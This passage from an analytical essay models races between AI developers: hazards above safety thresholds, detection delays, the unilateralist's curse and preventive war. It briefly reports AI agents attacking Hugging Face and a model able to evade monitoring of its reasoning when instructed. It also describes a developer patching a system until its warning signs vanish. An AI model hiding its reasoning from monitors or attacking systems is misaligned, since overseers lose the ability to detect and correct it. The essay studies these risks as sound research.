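The example's unit of time has no fixed length. If the firms discounted profits at 10% a year, one unit would be 30 years, and the two cutoffs would be hazards of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year. On that scale, a firm's own progress raises its profits by only about 7% a year. If progress raised profits faster, both cutoffs would be higher and the firms would accept more danger.

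### When both firms prefer the danger

At a hazard of 0.4, each firm prefers racing to pacing, even though racing brings a 33% chance of disaster in one unit of time. Neither would want to sign a binding agreement with the other to pace, so the firms have no coordination problem. Their interests conflict with those of everyone else, who would bear the disaster without a share of the profits.

This result depends on a disaster costing the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of the wider harm into account. To extend the example, suppose a disaster also costs each firm's owners a sum proportional to what the firm would be worth if both paced. At a hazard of 0.4, an additional loss of a quarter of that value makes pacing as good as racing. At a hazard of 0.1, the loss would have to be four times that value. Moderate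 liability could therefore be enough if the danger is high, but for smaller dangers that are still terrible for the public, the owners would have to risk much more than the company. A regulator would need to secure the money in advance, since it might not be able to collect after a disaster.

Company leaders presumably care about their own lives as well as profits, which should make them more careful than these firms. But their interests would still differ from the public's. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 study of existential risk and economic growth, finds that society invests far too little in reducing such risks even under fairly conservative assumptions, though its results are extremely sensitive to how risk-averse people are.

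Cooperation between the firms is not necessarily safe either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms are patient enough and profit enough from their own progress, both can do better than under pacing by taking turns to develop in the dangerous region. The discount rate in the example is too high for this. A regulator who sees the firms keeping an agreement would still have to check its terms.

### Sharp and gradual limits

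The example has a sharp limit, because the full danger begins as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. With a gradual limit, the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance:

λ(D) = κD

Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard for such cases, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold equally unattractive. With the other values unchanged, a slope κ of about 6.41 gives an effective hazard of 0.9. One unit of racing would take the firms 0.5 above the threshold, where the actual hazard is 3.2. The chance of disaster during that unit is 80%, compared with 59% under a sharp limit with a constant hazard of 0.9, which would deter the firms equally.

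A gradual limit has to be more dangerous than a sharp one to restrain firms equally, because its danger comes later. By then the firms have collected some of the profits from racing, and they discount the profits they could still lose. The same difference appears at the lower cutoff, where pacing becomes possible. One unit of racing has to bring a 39% chance of disaster with a sharp limit and about 51% with a gradual one.

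A gradual limit gives developers time to turn back, but just above it they have little reason to.

A gradual limit restrains impatient firms even less. The discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but when the hazard rises, less patient firms need a steeper slope before they will pace. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it. If that is also true of developers, fear of a gradual danger would make them less patient and partly undermine the restraint it should produce.

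### Faster safety research

When the threshold rises faster, firms that follow it can also develop faster, so they give up less by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the constant-hazard example, the cutoffs fall by half, to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.4, where racing was the only stable outcome, pacing becomes stable too and is worth more than racing (0.444 compared with 0.417). At a hazard of 0.9, racing is no longer stable.

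Safety research does less to discourage racing when the limit is gradual, because faster research also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, where the danger is low. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. In the example, the steepest slope at which racing is stable falls from about 7.5 at g = 0.5 to about 4 as g approaches 1. If the slope is below about 2, no value of g below 1 makes pacing stable.

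*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches a less hopeful conclusion about safety research. In its illustrative calibration, three laboratories race through the final stage of AI development with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories did not speed up, the risk would fall to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of their computing used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

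The two papers probably disagree because they model safety differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability up to a limit poses no danger, and research raises that limit, so a firm that stays within it gains from the research. The other paper has no such limit. Safety knowledge there reduces the danger by the same proportion at every level of capability, which makes moving faster less dangerous. If alignment does hold up to a limit, research that raises the limit should encourage restraint. Research that makes misaligned systems somewhat less harmful could encourage haste, although the overall risk still falls in the other paper's calibration.

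Constant speeds are also a doubtful assumption once AI takes part in research. Suppose AI doubles the firms' top speed from 1 to 2 while the threshold still rises at 0.5. The cutoffs rise from 0.5 and 1.0 to 1.5 and 3.0, so at a hazard of 0.9 racing is now the only stable outcome. If the speed of safety research also doubles, to 1, the cutoffs fall only to 1.0 and 2.0. The ratio between the two speeds is then unchanged, but a firm that paces gives up twice as much progress per unit of time as it did originally. Safety research would have to advance at 1.5, three times its original speed, to restore the original cutoffs.

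### When the leader is already too far above the limit

A pause stops a firm from getting further above the threshold, but the systems it already has remain dangerous until the threshold catches up. For firms a long way above it, the wait may not be worth the profits they give up. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms pause if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold, a gap that closes in about 0.12 units of time. If they are further above it, both keep racing.

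Raising the hazard makes the firms more willing to pause, but only up to a point. At a hazard of 5, they will wait if they are no more than about 0.17 above the threshold, which is roughly the maximum for any constant hazard in this example. At 20, the distance falls back to 0.11, because they would be unlikely to survive a longer wait. Pacing is the stable strategy at these hazards, but firms following it still race beyond these distances. An early agreement is therefore much more valuable than the same agreement made after both firms have crossed the limit.

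The outlook improves if both firms can immediately cut their systems' power back to the threshold, giving up the profits the extra power was earning. At a hazard of 0.9, they prefer this to racing when they are up to 0.15 above the threshold. At a hazard of 5, they prefer it up to 1.03 above, six times the greatest distance at which they would have paused. A developer that wants to keep this option needs to be able to withdraw copies, computing and access quickly, and to keep its customers and its own research from depending on the extra power.

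The usefulness of a pause also depends on whether the danger comes from having a system or from developing it. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that stopping is permanent and that only development is dangerous, so the danger ends when both firms stop. This is close to the ratchet, since each advance carries its own risk. If each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, both stop at or before the point where the danger of the next small advance equals the proportional gain in profit from making it alone.

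The point at which firms stop can still be very dangerous. In one version of the model, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 for every unit of progress, while progress raises the value of the whole market at a rate of 0.3. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, by which time the cumulative chance of disaster is 22%. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, moderate competition can keep them going until the hazard reaches 0.8 and the cumulative chance of disaster is 78%.

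### Why a greater danger deters here but not in Tan's model

In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter a state from deploying because the state suffers the same expected loss if its rival deploys first. Fudenberg and Koh find that a greater danger favours pacing. The results differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh raise the probability of disaster per unit of time, while Tan's result is about how bad the disaster is. A higher probability of disaster has some effect in Tan's model too, because a state wins no prize if its AGI is misaligned. In the earlier example, if the chance of alignment falls from 80% to 40%, the value at which a state deploys rises from 1.25 to 2.5.

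The more important difference is that a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change how much danger there is. There is no danger when both firms pace, and a leader can remove it for a time by following the threshold, even if its rival will race whatever happens. So the size of the loss matters as well as its probability, as the liability example showed.

But Tan's cancellation can still occur in their model. Suppose a firm is level with or behind a rival that will always race. The rival will be above the threshold whether or not the firm slows down, so the firm's choice affects only its profit in the meantime, not the danger. It therefore races at any hazard, even 100. Tan's result applies to a competitor that can't affect the danger and is sure its rival won't respond, but not to a clear leader or to two level firms that expect each other to pace.

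The pacing rule accounts for this difference by requiring restraint only from the firm that can reduce the danger and letting the other catch up. That is a lot to ask of the leader, because in return for safety it must give up its whole lead to a rival that may have done nothing to earn it.

### More firms, an uncertain limit and safety that costs money

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, only the more capable firm creates danger. If every system has its own power limit, a second system running above its limit is a second source of danger. If the two systems' hazards are separate, a firm that slows down alone removes only its own, so racing can remain stable until each system has a hazard of 1.0, or 2.0 in total, compared with 1.0 in the original model. Both firms still benefit from slowing together once the total reaches 0.5, so they can get stuck in a race they both dislike over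 a much wider range of total hazard.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, more competitors make this worse. With two laboratories, each accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points. That threshold rises to 8.3 points with three laboratories and 10.6 with four. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. The author chose the three-laboratory risk in advance for this scenario, so the figures are more informative about the direction of the effect than its size. If one of the three slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6%.

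The laboratories in that paper choose one speed and keep to it, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to think responses would help. In their companion model, the upper bound on how far firms go also holds for more than two firms. A firm that stops knows the others will see that it has stopped. Each of the others knows the same about the firms still going, and the last firm left also prefers to stop. The argument fails if firms can't see one another's progress promptly.

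The firms also know exactly where the threshold is. If they don't, even a sharp limit can affect them like a gradual one. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 above the limit, but the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between the lowest safe estimate and 0.3 above it. Firms that race from the lowest estimate expect some time without danger before they cross the real limit. Racing is then worth 0.410 to each of them on average, more than the 0.400 they get by keeping to the lowest estimate as it rises. With a known limit, it was worth only 0.345. The real danger above the limit has not changed, but permanent pacing at the lowest estimate is no longer stable. (This assumes that they don't find a better estimate on the way.)

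Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that nobody chooses how fast safety advances, since someone has to do the research and pay for the computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a laboratory can take this computing from its customers or from its capability research. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and so gives safety knowledge more time to grow, while taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Which option sacrifices less depends on how much customers would gain from having the finished system sooner.

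Whether the firms would pay to raise the threshold faster depends on whether they are already racing. Suppose they are pacing, and research can raise g from 0.5 to 0.6. This increases each firm's value by about 4%, so either would pay something for it, though less than it is worth to both together. If they are racing under a constant hazard, the research adds nothing to their value, because they are above the threshold and intend to stay there. They would stop funding the research that could have made pacing attractive, and a government that wanted them to change course would probably have to fund it instead.

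## What the competitors know about the limit and about each other

In the basic model of Fudenberg and Koh, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and see each other's progress at once. Real developers have to estimate both. If they misjudge the threshold, they can cause a disaster even if all of them want to avoid one. Misjudging a rival's progress can also be dangerous, and in some models even accurate knowledge of it can be.

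### The most optimistic estimate decides

Suppose five developers all want to stay below the limit, and each has an independent 10% chance of overestimating it by enough to cross it. The chance that all five stay below is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one crosses is 41%. With ten developers it is 65%, even though none of them is reckless. One crossing is enough to harm everyone, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the limit, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

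Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people can each take an action alone that affects them all, and each relies on their own judgment of whether it would do good. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The scientists aren't rivals and all want the same thing, so making developers less hostile to one another, for example by sharing the prize, would not remove the curse.

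Each developer can compensate by staying further below its own estimate of the limit. If errors follow a normal distribution, a lone developer that accepts a 10% chance of crossing needs a margin of 1.28 standard deviations. With five developers, keeping the chance that any of them crosses at 10% requires each to cut its own chance to about 2%, which takes a margin of 2.04 standard deviations, about 60% wider. A developer that keeps the wider margin falls behind any that don't.

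Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share their evidence before acting, or defer to what the group would decide. If only one developer wants to go ahead, it should also ask why the others stopped. This is good advice, but it's harder to follow when each system has its own power limit. A rival's caution may only mean that its system is worse, and competitors have reasons to hide the evidence that would show whether this is so.

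A rival's survival can mislead in the same way. In their companion model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster strikes when the leading firm crosses a single unknown threshold, so a follower runs no risk by advancing to a level the leader has already survived. But if limits differ between systems, the follower's system may fail at a level where the leader's was safe.

The 41% also depends on the developers making independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same flawed test, the chance that any of them crossed the limit would be only 10%, but they would all cross it together, and none of them would have a lower estimate to warn the others.

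### An uncertain limit weakens restraint

Laboratory experiments on climate change suggest that developers may not keep well away from the limit even when they know that they don't know where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had students in Germany play for real money in groups of ten. Each player could put up to twenty chips into a common pool, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Players could propose a group total and pledge their own contributions beforehand, but the proposals and pledges were not binding.

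Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, but the others contributed so little that they were almost certain to suffer the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose a group knows the threshold is 150 chips and has exactly 150 in the pool. A player who withholds a €1 chip saves 95 cents, since the chip would have paid back 5 cents, but triggers the €15 loss. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the pool holds 200, withholding a chip raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs the player 15 cents on average. That is less than the 95 cents saved, so every player has a reason to keep withholding chips.

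With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide, with a sharp dividing line between the two.

In the experiments, the chips stand for cuts in emissions and only their total matters, whereas a single AI developer could cross a limit alone. The students also risked €15 rather than their lives. But the effect of uncertainty on small steps still applies to an AI race. One more step near a known limit brings disaster, whereas one more step when the limit is uncertain brings a definite gain for a slightly higher chance of disaster. This is how Yudkowsky's imagined officials came to accept another 5%. The experiments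 also suggest that better estimates of the limit may not change behaviour until they are quite precise. Halving the range in the example from 100 chips to 50 would still leave each player better off withholding a chip.

### Knowing who is ahead

Knowing more about a rival can remove the reason to race. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can also increase the danger. They compared races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows everyone's. The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from their formulas. The higher the maximum capability, the more skill matters relative to risk-taking.

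| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it is more careful. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate. Because the more capable team always wins in this model, this is dangerous only when both teams are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, whether the teams are strong or weak. When capability matters a great deal, two weak teams are rarer than two closely matched ones, so public information is riskier. When enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the second row, public information can be safer.

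In Armstrong's model, even the smallest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead wins. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

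In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Learning that the rival is far ahead or far behind makes both sides more careful, while learning that it is close makes both cut corners. At lower m, luck matters more, so cutting corners is less likely to win a close race and the first effect is stronger. States that know the least are still at least as safe as those that know only their own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. On this view, openness about capabilities helps at first and becomes dangerous later.

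Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. But the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so correcting the mistake wasn't enough to stop the build-up.

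Enmity also affects how dangerous a close race is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a moderately hostile or weak laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A highly hostile laggard that is fairly close behind uses the technology while it is still behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

In these comparisons only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if each developer could push its own system past a limit. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its precautions partly protect a rival's victory. Each state chooses a safety level 45% lower when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's than when only the winner's count. This result assumes that enmity is 0.9, that neither state knows its own capability,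 and that neither was already taking full precautions.

### Knowing whether a rival has sped up

A firm that is pacing (developing no faster than the safety threshold rises) needs to know whether its rival is still pacing too. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In this version of their model, a new system stays secret until its developer deploys it, after a delay L. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can respond. When the rival finds out, it races too, but it never closes the gap.

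Take the values from the earlier examples: the firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, the discount rate is 3, the safety threshold rises at 0.5, and the hazard above the threshold is 0.9. The value of cheating is then

B(L) = ∫₀^L e^(−2.4s) ds + e^(0.5L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−2.9s) ds

The first term covers the period before the rival notices, and the second covers the open race that follows. The factor e^(0.5L) is the benefit of the lead the cheat keeps. Working out the integrals gives

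B(L) = 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

Pacing is worth 0.400. If the rival notices at once, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as an open race. Cheating becomes worth more than pacing when the detection delay, L, exceeds about 0.61, so pacing lasts only if firms detect each other's progress within that time. A firm that cheats undetected for 0.61 units of time gains a lead of 0.30, which makes its profit about 36% higher than in a race that started level.

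| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Detection matters most in the middle of this range, because firms prefer racing when the danger is small, even if they can see everything, and when it is large enough, a firm whose rival is pacing gains nothing by speeding up, no matter how long it could hide that. If a firm's own progress multiplied its profit about sevenfold in a year, one unit of time would be a year and 0.61 units would be about seven months, but the firms would then be far more impatient than real companies.

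The model probably understates the danger of secrecy, because in it hidden systems do no harm until their developers deploy them. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model. An internal system like that can cross its power limit while rivals don't know it exists.

But faster detection can also keep both firms racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's companion model, where stopping is permanent, each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and thinks the rival may be a type that never stops. A shorter delay makes it safer to stop first, because a rival that is willing to stop will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

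In their example, racing brings a 63% chance of disaster in one unit of time. Suppose each firm puts the chance that the other would ever stop at about 8%. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units on average to reach the other, the two can still stop together on an agreed date, but they may also keep racing. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm is too tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and they race until disaster. If it takes less than 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement to stop, even though a larger improvement would strengthen it.

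### Why the results fit together

In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, choose a safety level once, and can't respond to what the others choose. They may learn that the race is close, but they can't use that information to enforce restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can keep changing speed. Each has a reason to pace itself because the other will notice if it doesn't. So information about capability can make developers less careful even though information about behaviour helps them cooperate.

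An inspector could in principle tell developers the useful fact that each is within its limit without telling them how close the race is, which is dangerous to know. This is difficult in practice because an inspector who reports a violation also reveals that somebody has pulled ahead, and a developer may not trust a report that leaves out the details. Keeping the two kinds of information separate would matter most late in a decisive race, when it is most dangerous to know that a rival is close and most tempting to breach the limit secretly.

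Knowing who is ahead can also make agreements easier to reach. Bova and colleagues found that once firms know everyone's capabilities, they often accept a wider range of profit-sharing pledges and rarely want to leave a pledge they made before they knew. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition between a leader and a laggard, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself. In both cases the information comes with an agreement, whereas the teams in Armstrong's model learn about each other without one.

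### When everyone trusts their own system

None of this helps if developers don't believe in the limit. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is really 1.5 in the earlier example. If both firms knew this, they would pace without a treaty, and each would get 0.400. If both believe that their systems obey at any level of power, they think the hazard is zero and expect racing to be worth 0.500. They race, get 0.286 on average, and face a 78% chance of disaster in one unit of time. The firms have no conflict of interest here, either with each other or with the public. They simply have a false belief. (Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the hazard, so this is an extension of their result.)

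Perfect monitoring wouldn't help, because each firm would see its rival racing and be alarmed only by the competition. Firms can hold each other to a slower pace by threatening to race if the other cheats, but a firm that expects to do well in an open race has no reason to fear that threat.

If even one firm races because it doesn't understand the danger, a rival that does understand it will race too, unless the rival is clearly ahead, because slowing down alone wouldn't make it any safer.

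Visible warnings should correct a developer's mistaken belief that its system has no power limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer is 95% confident in this belief, and that a month of testing produces a warning sign 5% of the time if the belief is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. After one month with a warning, the developer's confidence should fall to 66%, and after a second, to 16%.

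But the developer may respond to the first warning by patching the system until the sign disappears. If the patch hides the sign without removing its cause, later quiet months are no evidence of safety, and confidence should stay at 66%. A developer that treats them as ordinary evidence will be 96% confident after four of them, more confident than it was before the warning. The programmers in Yudkowsky's story make this mistake, and OpenAI may have made a version of it shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

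Warnings sometimes change decisions, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but they are less likely to do so when a system can hide its lapses. If a month of testing produced a warning only 6% of the time when the system had a limit, a single warning would lower the developer's confidence only from 95% to 94%. This is why GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning when told to is worrying, even if it never does so unprompted.

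Competitors who see an accident at one company may take it as a warning that all such systems have a power limit, or they may conclude that the company was careless. The first conclusion favours pacing. The second may speed up the race, because each competitor then has another reason to build more powerful systems before the careless company does. Competitors are more likely to draw the right conclusion if the company publishes what caused the accident, since they can then test their own systems for the same fault.

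## How a safety limit changes the risk of war

In the models so far, competitors could only speed up, slow down or stop. States can also attack a rival's project before it succeeds. O'Connor's essay was about this danger, and he thought aligned AGI would not greatly increase it. If alignment holds only up to a power limit, a state has less reason to fear that a rival will dominate it, because the rival can't safely use all the power it has. But the state has another reason to attack, since the rival might exceed the limit and ruin them both.

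### Why states fight at all

War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. The stronger one would win a war 70% of the time, and each would lose 0.2 by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to the stronger state and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the weaker one. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.9 leaves both better off than fighting.

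In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would fail to find such a division. His main answers were that states have private information about their strength, which they can't credibly reveal, and that they can't always commit to keeping a bargain. Robert Powell later showed how a large, rapid shift in power can make every bargain fail because states can't commit to keeping it.

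AGI could make private information a bigger problem. O'Connor asked how a state would know whether an AGI was hiding in its radar or military communications. Suppose the weaker state has secretly put one there and knows that it would now win half the time, while the stronger state still expects to win 70% of the time. Their expected shares add up to 120% of what is in dispute. If each would lose less than 10% of it by fighting, no division satisfies both. The weaker state could announce its advantage, but a state without a hidden AGI could make the same claim, and proof would help the stronger state remove the AGI.

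The two sides may not know how powerful their AI systems can get before alignment fails. Each has seen its own system obey in peacetime and may expect it to obey in a war, when commanders would run it much harder. If both sides overestimate their limits, they also overestimate their chances of winning, and together they can demand more than there is to divide.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed leads developers to cut corners. If there is a power limit, Brundage has the better case, because a state that hurries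 through the uncertain period has less time to learn where its own limit is.

### Fast and slow progress

O'Connor imagined a leading state, the Hegemon, and a rising one, the Challenger. In a fast take-off, AGI improves itself so quickly that whoever gets it first has a permanent lead. If the Hegemon gets it first, the Challenger is too weak to do much about it. If the Challenger is about to get it, the Hegemon faces a choice like the one the United States faced while the Soviet Union was developing nuclear weapons. John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell were among those who favoured striking first, but American leaders thought the consequences would be too severe. O'Connor thought the case for striking would be even weaker with AGI, because other countries now have nuclear weapons and could retaliate. He also thought an agreement not to build military AGI wouldn't help, because states can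 detect a missile test but not an AGI test.

In a slow take-off, several states have AGIs of similar ability, and a narrow lead is a poor reason to start a war. O'Connor cited Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that races in quality lead to war less often than races in quantity, because a breakthrough can change the ranking at any time. He also thought that AGI might eventually help defenders more than attackers. But he thought it could also make war more likely, because AGI costs almost nothing to copy and leaders might believe they could confine a war to computer networks. If nobody could detect an intrusion, states might wear each other down with many small attacks.

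With a power limit, a fast take-off may leave the balance of power much as a slow one would, because the leader may have a far more powerful AGI than its rival but be unable to use most of that power safely. O'Connor expected a fast take-off to reduce the risk of war because nobody could resist the winner. But if the winner doesn't know about or believe in the limit, other states have a reason to resist while they still can.

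### When it pays to attack first

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The following example applies Powell's reasoning to a power limit. Both the example and its numbers are invented.

A state and its rising rival dispute a prize worth 1. If the state attacks now, it wins with probability p and pays a cost c. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize for the present. Once the rival is stronger, it will concede only what the state could get by fighting then, when its chance of winning will be p′. The future has a weight of d and the present a weight of 1 − d. There is also a probability q that the rival passes its power limit and ruins both states, which makes the future worth 0. The state attacks if

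p − c > (1 − d) + d(1 − q)(p′ − c)

The right-hand side is the best deal the rival could offer. If that deal isn't good enough, no bargain can prevent the war, because the rival can't commit to staying generous once it is strong. In one example, p = 0.7, c = 0.2 and d = 0.8.

| The rival's AI | Later chance of winning (p′) | Chance of ruin (q) | Attack now | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
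| Usable at full power | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Attack |
| Usable only up to a limit | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Peace |
| Usable only up to a limit, which the rival may overshoot | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.488 | Attack |

A limit that everyone respects prevents war here, because the rival's gain in strength is too small to be worth fighting over. But the state attacks once the chance that the rival will overshoot the limit exceeds 6.25%, assuming that ruin is no worse for the state than peacefully giving up the whole prize. If ruin is as bad as the prize is good (a payoff of −1), the threshold falls to about 1.8%. If ruin is ten times as bad as that (−10), the threshold falls to 0.24%.

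The example also assumes that an attack ends the danger, which is doubtful. The rival might rebuild its project in secret, or the victor might later overshoot with its own system. If ruin is worth 0 and the rival has a 10% chance of overshooting, attacking is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk to below 3%. If ruin is worth −10, cutting the risk to 9.6% is enough, because the state will sacrifice a lot for any reduction. But an attack that raises the risk leaves the state worse off, and a rival losing a war may well run its AI at full power because it has nothing left to lose.

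The decision depends on what the state's leaders believe. If they think their rival's AI will obey at any level of power, they will expect p′ to be 0.2 and attack, even if a limit would have kept it at 0.6. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a country leading the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He adds that governments have little control over such claims, because companies have strong reasons to make them when seeking investment.

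### What nuclear weapons still deter

In a chapter in the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population, but nobody can safely invade it because it has nuclear weapons. To escape this kind of deterrence, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence against them.

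Fearon doubts that it could do either with any confidence. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. With 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the whole operation would succeed only about 37% of the time. The defender can also add decoys, choose routes at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country.

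If Fearon is right, a state with nuclear weapons has much less reason to fear domination, and so less reason to attack first. His argument also applies to the state considering an attack, which would risk nuclear retaliation. In the example, a state that fears only domination will never attack if war costs it more than 0.5, because it does better by taking what it can now and conceding everything later.

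Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own, so his argument is less reassuring about a rival that overshoots the safety limit. If the rival has a 10% chance of overshooting and ruin is valued at −10, the state will accept losses of up to 1.3 from a war, provided the attack would end the danger. Nuclear retaliation could easily cause greater losses, but the threat of it is less likely to deter leaders who expect to lose their country anyway.

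### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, an assumption Fearon rejects. Some Americans want the United States to race to superintelligence because they expect this advantage. Katzke and Futerman conclude that such a race would defeat its own purpose.

If China and Russia expected American superintelligence to cancel out their nuclear weapons, they would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories needed to build it before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the two countries might hold back. They might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race them. The United States might hide the project, but a project that large is very hard to hide. Or China and Russia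 might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. If rivals can steal the research, the United States spends money on a lead that it doesn't keep. But if security is good enough to stop them, they have more reason to use force, and gathering the project in a few guarded sites makes it easier to destroy.

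A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. An advantage is decisive only if it comes too fast for rivals to respond, and control methods are least likely to keep up with progress that fast. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a handful of people power over everyone else in their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

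A power limit strengthens this argument. To dominate every rival, a state has to run its system at enough power to overwhelm their armies and their AI. If the system's limit is below that level, the state can't gain a decisive advantage and keep control of the system. Rivals who attacked to prevent permanent domination would be trying to stop something that no state could achieve, although the danger of ruin would be real. The argument doesn't apply to a state that wants only an ordinary technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate and more defensible aim.

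### Deterrence by sabotage

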